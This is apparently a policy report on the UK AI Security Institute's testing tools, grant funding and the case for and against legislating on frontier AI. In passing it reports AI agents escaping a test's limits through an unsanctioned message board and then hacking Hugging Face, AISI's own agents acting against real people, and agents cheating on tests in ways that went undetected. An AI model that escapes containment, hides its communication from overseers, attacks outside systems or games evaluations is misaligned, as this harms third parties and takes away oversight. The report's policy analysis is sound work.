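Inspect keeps detailed logs, so a second laboratory can work out why two scores differ or, if the first laboratory shares its set-up, copy it exactly. The most direct check on consistency would be for several laboratories to run the same task on the same model independently and compare the scores. AISI's case for Inspect relies on the number of users and their testimonials.

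Ready-made tests should help more than the framework alone, because they fix the questions and the usual way of asking them. Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals* introduced a collection of several dozen in November 2024. The institute built it with Arcadia Impact, a non-profit, and Canada's Vector Institute, and by June 2026 it contained more than 200 tests. CAISI based its version of Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, on the one in this collection, so the British and American governments started from the same code for at least one test.

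But users doubted some of the tests and spent time on their own quality checks, according to feedback that Arcadia Impact, which maintains the collection, gathered in the autumn of 2025 from six people at the institute and two at CAISI. Some tests crashed, some failed silently, for example by failing to detect that an agent had cheated, and some behaved differently after updates to other software they relied on. Two laboratories that share a faulty test may get the same wrong result.

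Public tests become less informative over time, because newer models' training data may include the answers. The institute's private tasks reduce this problem, but outsiders can't use them to check its results.

### A shortage of money for maintenance

Arcadia Impact made these faults public because it was short of money. It had managed the collection under contracts with the institute since January 2025 and had delivered work worth about £110,000. For September to November it expected £53,000 and had asked for funding for the equivalent of three full-time staff, up from one and a half. It got enough for 1.2 because of budget constraints at the institute and a new requirement to include value added tax in the price.

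The maintainers estimated that they needed at least 68 hours of engineering time, presumably per week, to answer bug reports promptly, and expected to have fewer than 45. They raised the $50,000 they asked for on Manifund, a website for charitable grants. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, gave $10,000 from a budget he distributes for the site. He thought the work deserved hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars from a larger funder.

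The institute had tens of millions of pounds a year but left private donors to fund part of the upkeep of a tool that its own staff called "core". It may have had better uses for the money. But other laboratories can rely on shared software only if someone maintains it, and maintenance is less attractive to funders than announcing something new. The collection has since more than doubled in size, though a larger collection needs more maintenance.

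### The tools opened in June 2026

On 18 June 2026 the institute published its Engineering Playbook, a guide to the systems it uses to test powerful agents, with links to the code it had released. The guide has five layers. "Evaluate" covers the tests, and "Isolate" covers ways to contain an agent that might do damage. "Connect" manages the traffic to the companies that supply models, so that an organisation can check what its researchers did and what it cost. "Run" is the platform on which researchers work, and "Scale" lets them run the largest open-weight models on a supercomputer.

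AISI suggested that other organisations could use the Playbook as a plan for "building their own AISI". It spares them the trial and error of working out what equipment they need, but they still have to find the engineers and the computers. It also can't ensure that they use good judgement. In July, a month after AISI published this advice on matching containment to risk, its own agents acted against real people. AISI has promised to keep updating the Playbook.

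UK AISI says it released two smaller tools in the following months. Optstop saves computing by stopping a test once the estimate is precise enough. Transect helps people follow what an agent did over a long task and check their interpretation against the record. Both tools address problems the institute had met in its own work, and it is too early to tell how many others will use them.

### Three grant schemes

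Between 2024 and 2026 the institute announced about £40m for outside research, some of it from partners.

| Scheme | Opened | Total | Size of each grant | Awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic Safety Grants | October 2024 | £8.5m, including £4m for the first phase | Up to £200,000 | 20 |
| Challenge Fund | March 2025 | £5m | £50,000 to £200,000 | No public count |
| Alignment Project | July 2025 | £27m, with partners | £50,000 to £1m | 60 |

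The Systemic Safety Grants fund research on what happens when hospitals, banks, courts and other institutions come to rely on AI. AISI expected the findings to help governments and others decide which precautions to invest in. The institute's partners were two public research funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*. The two funders led the assessment. More than 300 teams applied. Over 150 outside reviewers cut the list to 82, and an expert panel assessed those before the institute made the final choice, according to AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience*.

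The 20 grant winners, announced in April 2025, included a University of Oxford team studying AI agents that operate computers and an Alan Turing Institute project on AI-generated disinformation during security incidents. Another grant went to the science centre of the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, for work on AI in high-hazard industries. This project's findings can be put into practice most directly, because the regulator can apply them itself.

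The institute expected results within 12 months, by the spring of 2026. Recipients have probably published papers, but the institute doesn't seem to have produced an account of what the 20 projects found or who has used the findings. Use of the findings is hard to trace even where it looks likely. Carl Macrae of the University of Nottingham received a grant to develop ways of investigating AI incidents and learning from them. The government's October 2026 plans on incident reporting cover similar ground, but there is no public evidence that officials drew on his work. There is also no sign of a second phase, for which the institute had £4.5m left.

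The Challenge Fund was more closely tied to the institute's own testing. It funded research on subjects such as cyber-attacks and ways to bypass safeguards. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* put its budget at £5m. According to AISI's *Grants*, applicants had to propose research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". That is the right condition for this kind of funding, though applicants have an obvious reason to say they meet it. The institute paid monthly in arrears, after researchers had reported on agreed milestones.

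Applications closed on 1 August 2025, according to Contracts Finder (2025), the government's procurement website. If the institute spent the whole £5m, it funded between 25 and 100 projects. Outsiders can't assess the results without a list of these projects.

### The Alignment Project

The institute's Alignment Project pools money from governments, companies and charities for alignment research, which is research on making AI systems do what people intend and keeping them under human control. At the project's launch, the UK government invited partners to contribute research grants, cloud computing or venture capital for alignment start-ups.

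The fund began with £15m. Its early backers included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and the charity Schmidt Sciences. By February 2026 it had reached £27m with the help of OpenAI, Microsoft, the Australian government and others, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. More than 800 teams from 42 countries applied. The institute shortlisted 101, helped them improve their plans and budgets, and funded 60, with an average grant of about £450,000.

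Most of the winners don't work for AI companies, and several come from fields that had little to do with AI safety:

- LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning.
- The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the theory of incentives to AI. One of their questions is whether making a system remember or forget particular things could help to control its behaviour.
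- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what kind of model training will produce.

Some of this research probably wouldn't have happened without the fund, because economists and physicists can't easily get an AI company to pay for it. No one knows yet whether the research will make any AI system safer. The institute announced the awards less than ten months ago and has not reported that any developer has adopted a result.

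The field is so small that most people who know it well enough to judge proposals have a stake in the outcome. According to DSIT, the project's advisory board includes Bengio and Sydney Levine, a scientist at Google DeepMind. Separate reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, and nothing suggests that Bengio influenced the award to LawZero.

### Small sums, and who benefits from them

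The Alignment Project's £27m is more fairly compared with other spending on safety research than with worldwide spending on AI, beside which it is almost nothing. It is more than three times the size of the AI Safety Fund, which leading developers and philanthropists set up in late 2023 and which had just over $10m, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The project can make a large difference to academic alignment research and still have little effect on the companies, which can hire the best of these researchers whenever they like.

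Another objection is that the state is paying for work that developers should fund themselves, since a more reliable model is also a better product. OpenAI contributed £5.6m, about a fifth of the total, and can use whatever research the rest pays for. But a company has little reason to pay for research that its rivals can read. For example, if a discovery cost £20m and was worth £10m to each of five developers, they would gain £30m in total by funding it together, but any one of them would lose £10m by funding it alone. A shared fund avoids this problem, and a government body that doesn't compete with the companies is well placed to run it. If the institute published each partner's contribution, it would be easier to judge whether the public is getting a fair deal.

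Taking developers' money gives the institute another reason not to offend them, though the money goes to outside researchers rather than the institute's testers.

The partnership doesn't oblige a developer to do anything else. Anthropic had backed the Alignment Project from the start but still withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute in September 2026. Grants can't pressure an unwilling developer either, because the companies don't need the money.

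### Computing power

University researchers often can't afford to run large models. The Alignment Project therefore offers its grant-holders cloud computing and credits for using commercial models, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*. The institute hopes this will let academics run experiments that are usually beyond their reach. That is plausible, but it hasn't published how much computing it has provided or which results depended on it. The credits only help researchers study models already on sale.

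The state provides the institute's own computing. The institute has priority access to £1.5bn of public computing, but that investment is for government and academia as a whole, so the institute's share is much smaller. Ministers can also change such plans, as they did in August 2024, when the Labour government shelved £1.3bn of its predecessor's computing projects, including a supercomputer in Edinburgh that it revived the following year.

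The main benefit for testing is independence from developers' servers. With enough computing power, the institute can run the largest open-weight models itself, retrain them and examine their internal workings without needing permission.

### People who move on

Some former staff continue to use the institute's methods elsewhere. Allaire now develops Inspect from outside government. Jay Bailey, a founding member of the institute who spent 20 months on its cyber and autonomy team, became technical lead for Inspect Evals at Arcadia Impact. The institute's 2024 agreements with its American and Canadian counterparts also provided for staff exchanges.

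Cavanaugh and Camilleri see a commercial benefit too, because British testing companies could hire people who already know Inspect. They estimate that the industry that checks AI systems, from model testers to verification firms, already employs 12,500 people in Britain. It is hard to show that the institute trained many of them, because some of its best-known staff were experts before they arrived and no one seems to have published figures on where people go when they leave. Staff who leave for AI developers may improve safety there, but the institute then has to replace them.

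### Whether the institute should fund research at all

In November 2026 Cavanaugh and Camilleri argued that the institute should not become a research funder. They consider its technical staff its most important asset and want them to concentrate on work that no one else can do. They would rather the institute turned Inspect into an industry standard and helped decide which capabilities testing companies need before they check critical infrastructure. For larger research projects, such as finding ways to identify and trace AI agents, they suggest a partnership with ARIA, the public research funder, in which the institute would advise on priorities and lend its experts.

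The institute had already funded research through three schemes. With over a hundred technical staff, it can probably spare the time this work takes, unless most of it falls on a few alignment specialists. This estimate rests on invented rates. If staff spent two days helping each of the Alignment Project's 101 shortlisted teams, that would take 202 days, or nearly a year's work for one person. Supervision could easily take longer. One day a month on each of 60 projects would be 720 days a year, more than three full-time jobs.

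The institute could reduce its administrative burden by leaving more of the work to the research councils, as it did with the Systemic Safety Grants. The councils know how to run a competition, but they are less likely to know which alignment proposals are promising. Companies also might not have contributed to a fund without the institute's reputation behind it.

In 2024 the Social Market Foundation, a think tank, proposed using £10m of the institute's existing budget as seed money for companies that develop technology to check AI systems. The government has since planned a separate £11m fund for that purpose. This seems better, because the institute might otherwise have had to judge tools made by companies it had funded.

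The institute may already be scaling back its grants. In February 2026 it promised to open applications for another round of the Alignment Project that summer. By August, according to the project's website, applications were closed and a similar programme in 2026 was unlikely, though the institute still expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason for the change.

### If developers ended early access

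Inspect would keep working, because it needs no special permission. The institute and anyone else could use it to test open-weight models, and closed ones through ordinary customer accounts. A developer could ban an account that sent too many harmful requests, but it would struggle to ban every university and non-profit that uses the software. A developer therefore can't entirely avoid public testing once it has released a model. Meridian Labs and the other contributors could maintain Inspect if the institute closed, though Arcadia Impact's experience suggests they might have trouble paying for it.

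Grants from public money could also continue. The Alignment Project would be more vulnerable, since a developer that had fallen out with the government might stop contributing, but most of its research doesn't require access to unreleased models. Public computing would become more valuable because the institute would have to do more of its work on open-weight models.

If the institute lost access to new models, staff training would suffer most. Recruiting would be harder, and after a year or two the institute's researchers would have less to teach others. Better software and more grants couldn't make up for this, because neither lets the institute examine a closed model before its release.

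## The argument for building expertise before writing law

The ministers who founded the institute presented voluntary testing as a stage on the way to legislation. They argued that a government should understand frontier models before it writes rules for them, so it should hire experts first and legislate later. No minister set out this case for capacity-first sequencing in full, but it needs four premises:

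1. Good rules for frontier models require technical knowledge that the British state lacked in 2023.
2. The state can get that knowledge without compelling anyone.
3. Ministers and Parliament will turn the knowledge into law in time.
4. The harm done while the country waits is tolerable.

So far, the promise that law will follow looks like the weakest part of the argument. The claim about harm partly depends on that promise, because a short gap in the law is easier to tolerate than an indefinite one.

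### Who made the argument

A week before the Bletchley Park summit, Sunak promised "not to rush to regulate" (*Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023). He asked how anyone could write sensible laws for "something we don't yet fully understand", and said the government would build its own ability to evaluate models. Developers were then the only people testing their models, and Sunak didn't think the country should rely on their word.

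The government's response to the consultation on its AI white paper, DSIT's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), also promised a law, stating that every country would eventually have to legislate "once understanding of risk has matured". Until then, the government's main problem was that it knew too little, and the institute would supply the knowledge.

By November 2024 Labour was in power and Peter Kyle thought it was time to legislate. According to the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2024), he called the institute "a real success" and promised a law that would compel developers to submit models for testing before release. The law would also turn the institute into an arm's-length body with "a bit of independence and a long-term future".

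Narayan's comparison with the factory inspectors of 1833 is the most recent version of the argument, but it supports only part of it. Parliament had been passing laws on the mills since 1802, and the inspectors learned about the mills by using legal powers they had from the start. Parliament drew on their experience in 1844 when it made owners fence off dangerous machinery. The example supports legislating while hiring experts better than it supports hiring experts first and legislating later.

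### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government can easily change its course but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, companies and customers depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. In one of Collingridge's examples, a British royal commission in the 1900s thought the worst thing about cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. People had built towns and working lives around driving before they understood its more serious harms.

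Sunak's government worried mostly about acting too early. In its statement to Parliament, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 6th February 2024* (2024), it warned that premature legislation could stifle innovation and burden businesses. Government testers reduce this risk by helping ministers understand the technology sooner. They help with the risk of acting too late only if ministers use their findings before the technology becomes too entrenched to change.

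Collingridge recommended decisions that are easy to reverse and ways of discovering mistakes early. He didn't think better forecasting would solve the problem. Parliament can follow his advice and still legislate, for example by letting ministers update a law's thresholds or by making the law expire unless Parliament renews it. The fear of being stuck with a bad early law is therefore a stronger argument against a rigid law than against one designed to change.

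### How much a first law needed to know

On the day of Sunak's speech, Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute called the idea that nobody understands AI "overly bleak", because researchers had spent years explaining how it works and mapping its social and ethical risks (Oxford Sparks, *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech*, 2023). His objection is fair for risks like discrimination, but Sunak was also talking about AI helping people build weapons and about loss of control, which researchers had barely begun to measure. A month later, Viscount Camrose, then the AI minister, told peers that the evidence needed to legislate on frontier AI did not exist anywhere in the world (House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023).

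A stronger objection is that some laws need much less knowledge than others. Parliament would have to know how to measure risk before it could ban models above a certain level of risk. To make developers hand over models for testing, it would only have to decide which developers to include, which versions they must supply and for how long. By February 2024 DSIT had a rough answer on which developers to include. It suggested the few companies whose models passed a threshold based on the computing power used in training and on test results in dangerous subjects. By October 2024 the institute had published how long its tests took and which versions it wanted. After 2023, then, lack of knowledge was no longer a good reason for not passing an access law.

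Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, thinks most of the rules already exist, because most frontier developers have accepted the Seoul commitments and the government could enforce them. But the Seoul text leaves so much to each company that a court would struggle to say when one had broken it. Kyle spoke as if putting the voluntary code into law would compel testing before release, but neither summit's text requires companies to submit models. Parliament would have to write that duty from scratch, and the institute's experience would help it do so.

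### Learning without compulsion

A state that relies on voluntary cooperation learns only what companies choose to show it, and AI companies have become more secretive in general. Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models scores them on how much they disclose. Influence's *December AI policy update* (2025) reported that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and that only four of 13 companies had comprehensively evaluated risks before releasing their models. DSIT had anticipated some of this, warning in 2024 that commercial incentives might not match the public interest, and that a voluntary scheme would become much harder to run if more companies built such models.

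The best reply is that the institute learned a great deal, and sooner than a law would have allowed. According to the UK Parliament's record, a minister told MPs soon after Bletchley that the next set of models would arrive within six months, while legislation takes about a year on average. If the institute had waited for legal powers, it would have missed the chance to test those models when they arrived.

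Critics of the government largely accept this. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports the view of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that wants a dedicated AI regulator. In July 2026 the research body said the AI Security Institute had built world-class technical capacity, but complained that this capacity was disconnected from regulatory action.

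This premise has therefore held up better than the others, though Anthropic's refusal to submit Mythos 5.1 shows that it may not hold for ever. Knowledge of frontier models goes out of date within months, so if ministers lose access to the models before they draft a law, they can't expect to still have the expertise they built up.

### Three years of promised legislation

Camrose said in November 2023 that the government had no philosophical objection to a law but "no set timeline" for one. That month's King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for new laws, included no AI bill.

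Labour made a firmer promise in its 2024 manifesto, pledging binding regulation on "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech of July 2024 repeated the aim of placing requirements on these companies. Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech* pointed out that neither the speech nor the briefing notes explained what the requirements would be. According to Nover's *From Sunak to Starmer*, ministers had apparently prepared to announce a bill but pulled it at the last minute without disclosing why.

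In November 2024 Kyle said he would legislate within the next year, according to TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*. The government also told the Commons technology committee that it agreed a law specific to frontier developers was needed and that it would consult on one shortly (Radmore, *Government responds on governance of AI*).

In early 2025 the government delayed the bill until the summer at the earliest. That February Lord Vallance, the science minister, described frontier models as "the unregulated area" and promised legislation only "in due course" (Parallel Parliament, *Monday 10th February 2025*, 2025). Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* attributed the delay to fear of a backlash from the new Trump administration, and Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee, suspected the same. But a senior Labour source told *The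 Guardian* that there were still "no hard proposals" for what the law would contain.

Both explanations may be true, and each is a problem for the argument. If the US government was the obstacle, waiting had made legislation harder, as Collingridge would have predicted, although this was because American politics had changed, not because the technology had become harder to control. In February 2024 DSIT could still cite American reporting requirements as a sign that other countries were moving towards binding rules. If the obstacle was the lack of proposals, more than a year of testing had not yet given ministers a draft, although part of the institute's purpose was to supply the knowledge for one.

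From then on ministers increasingly answered questions about a law by describing the institute. Asked about one in July 2025, Vallance told peers how the institute tested companies' models and found their weaknesses (Parallel Parliament). In November a minister could not confirm the timing of any bill (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, 2025), and in December Liz Kendall, Kyle's successor, all but confirmed that there wouldn't be one (Influence). The promised consultation had apparently not begun by January 2026, when a minister told peers that the government would update them if it brought one forward (Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*).

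In February 2026 Narayan, the minister, told MPs and peers that the institute had unparalleled access to models before release and that there was "no reason" to think it needed a different institutional design, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026). Narayan thus treated the institute's success as a reason to leave it alone, where Kyle had seen a reason to put it into law, but promised to keep the question under review.

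In March, Lewis Silkin's *DRCF Responsible AI Forum 2026* (2026) cited a *Financial Times* report that an AI bill was unlikely that spring. The King's Speech of 13 May did not include one (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*). In September, *The Guardian* reported that plans to compel testing before release had lapsed in Starmer's last months as prime minister. If that is right, someone in government was probably still working on compulsory testing after Narayan had told Parliament it was unnecessary.

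Burnham's government has neither promised an AI law nor ruled one out. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that on 8 September it declined to support a backbencher's bill to ban superintelligent AI but said it was exploring narrower measures on national security. At Labour's conference soon afterwards, Narayan refused to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" and claimed that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. A lawyer quoted in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) thought this overstated the law, because a developer that trains on unlicensed work mainly risks a civil claim from the owners. Even if Narayan were right, copyright law would not restrict models that companies train in America and sell in Britain.

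Parliament has passed narrower AI laws in the meantime. The Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026, contains several AI provisions, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*. Ministers noticed that some chatbots were unregulated and added a power over them to the bill when it was already before Parliament. The state can therefore legislate fairly quickly on what it learns when the harm is familiar and few people will defend it, but it hasn't yet done so for the dangers the institute was set up to study.

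### Voluntary schemes that did become law

The history of medicines regulation in Britain offers a better defence of waiting than ministers have given. When Narayan appeared before the human rights committee, Baroness Chakrabarti objected that medicines need approval before sale and AI models don't. Narayan replied that AI was more like the internet. But Britain's approval of medicines also began without legal powers. After thalidomide caused severe birth defects, the government set up a Committee on Safety of Drugs in 1963. The industry's trade associations promised that their members would not market a new drug against the committee's advice. Parliament then made licensing compulsory in the Medicines Act of 1968.

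The regulation of fertility treatment followed a similar path. In the Lords debate of January 2026, a peer praised the government of 1982 for asking the philosopher Mary Warnock to study the ethics of embryo research long before many of the techniques existed. Warnock's committee recommended a statutory licensing body in 1984. The next year, doctors and medical researchers set up a voluntary licensing body, which inspected clinics until the statutory body created by an Act of 1990 took over.

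In both cases, about five years passed between the voluntary scheme and the law. On that timetable, Britain would legislate on frontier models in about 2028, so three years of delay don't prove it never will. However, the drug companies had promised to obey the committee, whereas AI developers have promised at most to consider what testers find. Fertility doctors also worked in Britain and couldn't easily escape a British law. Five years is also a long time in AI. In the institute's first tests, in late 2023, models could do fewer than one in ten of its apprentice-level hacking tasks.

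### The harm done while waiting

Ministers' main answer to the danger of delay is that the government could regulate quickly if things went wrong, as Narayan has said (Hersey, 2026, *How AI sovereignty has eclipsed safety as UK government's prime concern*). Parliament has shown it can legislate quickly, passing the Coronavirus Act in under a week in March 2020.

But an ordinary bill takes about a year, as the government pointed out when defending voluntary testing. At the rate the institute estimated in February 2026, the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete grows almost sixfold in that time. A law that ministers began drafting after a warning would therefore apply to much more capable models than the ones that prompted it. An emergency law would pass sooner, but unless officials had drafted it in advance, it would be the sort of rushed legislation that Sunak wanted to avoid.

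The harm so far is hard to attribute to the lack of a testing law. On 30 November 2026 Burnham confirmed a cyber-attack on the Department for Work and Pensions that had probably involved AI tools. *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* (Khan, 2026) notes that the prime minister responded with principles but no commitment to legislate. The attack shows the danger is real, but nobody has said publicly which tools the attackers used. If they used an open-weight model, a British law on testing before release might have made no difference.

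Waiting to legislate is easiest to defend for harms that grow gradually, because a government can see them coming and correct its course, but much harder for a catastrophe that might come without a smaller warning. Sunak thought a loss of control over AI was very unlikely but extremely serious. PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI Bill* quotes Kyle as saying it "would be catastrophic" and that the world must avoid it at all costs. Anyone who believes that should want the period without a law to be short, even if nothing terrible has happened yet.

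### The European Union legislated first

The EU began writing its law before it built expertise. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the draft had no specific rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them during the negotiations and reached agreement in December 2023. Early the next year, the Commission set up an AI Office to enforce these rules, with a planned staff of about 140. The EU calls the Act the first legal framework for AI, and Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* repeats that description.

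European officials therefore had a deadline fixed by statute. The Act came into force in August 2024, but the Commission couldn't use its powers over general-purpose models until August 2026. In between, it had to recruit people who understood the models, while independent experts drafted the code of practice that fills in the technical detail. Britain, by contrast, has delayed the law itself and set no end date.

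Legislating first also caused problems. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. That threshold is a crude guide to danger, because developers keep building more capable models with the same amount of computing, though legislators let the Commission change it without a new Act, much as Collingridge would have advised. The EU moved to postpone the Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI partly because the technical standards that companies needed weren't ready, which is the sort of trouble Sunak predicted for governments that legislate too early.

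It is too soon to say which order produces better testing. In August 2026 the Commission had legal powers but little experience of using them, while the institute had tested more than 30 models but still could not require developers to give it access to new ones. The European case does show that a legislature can pass a law on frontier models before its officials fully understand the technology, provided the law gives those officials enough time and flexibility to learn.

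### How ministers would have known they were ready

If expertise has to come before law, someone must decide when there is enough of it. DSIT said in 2024 that the government would legislate "when we are confident that it is the right thing to do". Nobody outside the government can check whether ministers are confident, and there seems to be no published measure of how much expertise would be enough.

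Ministers did describe what would show that voluntary cooperation had failed. DSIT thought countries would want binding rules if voluntary measures no longer matched the risk. A bishop asked Camrose what would happen if companies declined to follow the government's safety suggestions. He replied that, if they had broken no existing rule, their refusal would be "a piece of evidence" for regulating, and quickly. OpenAI came close to such a refusal in April 2026, when it released GPT-5.5 before the institute could check the repaired safeguards, and Anthropic arguably went further by withholding Mythos 5.1. Neither incident led to a bill, but Camrose's party was out of office by then and his remark did not bind its successors.

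A sensible test of readiness is whether the institute could tell the people drafting a law what to write. It would need to know which models to cover, what access testers need, how long the tests take and which existing laws apply. The institute had answered the questions about access and time by the end of 2024. Working out which existing laws apply was a job for the rest of government, and MPs had asked in 2023 for an analysis of the gaps in AI regulation. When Onwurah asked in February 2026 whether that analysis was finished, Narayan had not seen a single study of the gaps across all of AI and could point only to work on particular harms, such as those from chatbots.

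Without a criterion for legislating agreed beforehand, ministers can treat almost any outcome as a reason to wait. A law looks unnecessary while developers cooperate, and if they stop, it may seem likely to end whatever access Britain has left. Waiting would be harder to justify if the government published a trigger, such as a promise to introduce a bill if a leading developer twice released a model without giving the institute time to run its standard tests. But developers would then know exactly how little they had to do to avoid a law.

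## Which legal powers have been proposed, and the case against them

The narrowest proposed law would only let the institute obtain models for testing, while the broadest would stop companies from training large models without a licence. Ministers' objections are much stronger against some proposals than others.

| Design | Who could demand a model | Who could stop a release in Britain |
|---|---|---|
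| Right of access | The institute | Nobody |
| Licensing regulator | The institute | The institute |
| Independent technical body | Another authority, if anyone | Another authority, if anyone |
| Separate regulator | The regulator, advised by the institute | The regulator |
| International agreement, no British law | Depends on the agreement | Depends on the agreement |

### A right of access for the institute

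Under the narrowest proposal, Parliament would require the largest developers to let the institute test their new models and would fine any that refused. Developers would still decide when to release the models. Peter Kyle promised compulsory testing of roughly this kind in 2024.

The effect on British launches would depend largely on the deadline. If developers had to wait for the institute to finish testing, a launch could slip by several weeks. If they only had to supply the model a fixed number of days beforehand, the institute would test what it could in that time and the launch could go ahead. The law would also have to cover versions without safeguards, or a developer could comply by supplying only the version customers get.

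A right of access doesn't determine what happens when the institute finds something alarming. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 before the institute could check the repaired safeguards, and an access law would not have stopped the company from doing so.

### The institute as a licensing regulator

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* contains the most far-reaching design. ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI, wants the institute to become a regulator that issues three kinds of licence:

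- a training licence for developers of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, the figure at which the EU presumes a systemic risk. Applicants would submit plans for managing the risks, including how to shut the model down;
- a computing licence for data centres and cloud companies that can perform more than 10¹⁷ calculations a second. They would have to track their hardware and check who their customers are;
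- an application licence for companies that build products on a licensed model, with automatic approval unless the product makes the model significantly more capable.

The threshold for licensing data centres is low compared with the one for licensing models. A data centre running at 10¹⁷ calculations a second would need 10⁸ seconds, or a little over three years, to train one model that requires a licence. About a hundred Nvidia H100 chips, a type that AI companies were already using in 2023, can reach that speed. Some universities and small cloud companies would therefore need a computing licence although they couldn't realistically train a frontier model. Most of the paperwork would fall on data centres that pose little danger, although a low threshold does make it harder to hide a large training run by splitting it between small centres.

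ControlAI would also ban developers from building AI that surpasses people at general tasks, or AI that improves or develops other AI, and a new AI Security Board could order a model shut down. The ban on AI improving AI would affect the leading developers immediately. AI companies already use AI to build their next models, according to a letter from the institute's directors that Burnham read to MPs on 30 November (transcript in Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). A ban may be justified if ControlAI is right about the danger, but Britain could enforce it directly only on companies that train models in Britain. It could do little about the others except keep their products out.

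### An independent institute without regulatory powers

In September 2024 the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, and the experts it convened recommended that the AI Security Institute not become a regulator. *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* proposed a statutory body at arm's length from ministers that would advance the science of testing, promote international standards, and support private assessors who check developers' safety practices. The model for this body was the National Data Guardian, who issues guidance on health data but leaves enforcement to the Information Commissioner.

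Alongside this design, the think tank wanted binding duties on well-resourced developers to manage risks and report on them. It wanted Parliament to let other authorities set details such as thresholds and access to models, and update them as the technology changed. It left open who would enforce the duties, but thought that a new regulator might eventually be necessary and that ministers could perhaps hold interim powers.

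The institute would therefore gain protection from ministers but no power over developers. The rest of the law would determine whether anyone could compel a developer to hand over a model.

### A separate regulator that the institute advises

Parliament could instead give the powers to a new regulator and keep the institute as its technical expert. The institute would test a model and report what it found, and the regulator could then demand a fix or halt British sales. Air accident investigators and the Civil Aviation Authority divide their work the same way.

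In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an oversight body "with teeth" that would regulate the entire AI supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). The committee had found that no single body coordinates the regulation of AI, and that developers can too easily pass liability to the companies and public bodies that use their systems. It was concerned with discrimination, privacy and people's ability to get redress. A regulator with that remit would have to deal with facial recognition and workplace monitoring as well as frontier models, and might have little time left for models that are good at hacking.

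A narrower regulator could concentrate on frontier models, but it would compete with the institute for the same few experts. It would also need time to recruit, as the European Commission did.

### The ten gaps that MPs identified

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened its inquiry on 13 October by hearing from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns. On 18 November it published *Guardrails for growth*, which identifies ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety:

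1. no definition of acceptable harm or of risk thresholds;
2. no statutory powers to obtain access to models;
3. no independent verification of developers' safety claims;
4. too little control over training, containment and a developer's own use of a model before release;
5. no requirement for evidence of safety before release;
6. no mandatory reporting of incidents;
7. no power to restrict or halt a model's deployment;
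8. too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse;
9. inadequate rules on liability and redress;
10. too little protection for whistleblowers.

The committee made recommendations on every gap, including the lack of legal powers to access models. It called the institute's work "invaluable" and wanted to protect the voluntary cooperation behind it, but did not think cooperation was enough. It thought the government should decide which risks society accepts and answer to Parliament for that decision.

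The committee treats access to models and the power to halt them as separate gaps, so Parliament could fill one without the other. But access is more useful if the government has also defined which risks are unacceptable. Otherwise the institute could find that a model helps novices make a pathogen, and nobody would know whether the result was bad enough to justify action.

Closing the fourth gap would extend the law furthest beyond what the institute does now. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, then hacked Hugging Face. Chi Onwurah described the incident in her House of Commons letter to Narayan of 4 September and asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. A right to test models shortly before release would not have prevented the attack, because the agents acted during the developer's own testing.

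The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee thought no single law would be enough and suggested combining rules for known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. The duty to prevent harm resembles the one in the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which requires employers to protect people as far as is reasonably practicable and leaves many of the details to regulations and guidance. Such a duty would not go out of date with each new model, but someone would still need access to the models to check whether developers were meeting it.

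### What ministers have offered

In October the government said it would consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and related rules to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services from AI risks. The Cabinet Office said these risks included autonomous systems that evade human oversight. The government would also examine how to identify and report near misses, and it promised to support AI verification, which means checking developers' claims about how they build and test their systems. Narayan said the government would legislate "wherever necessary".

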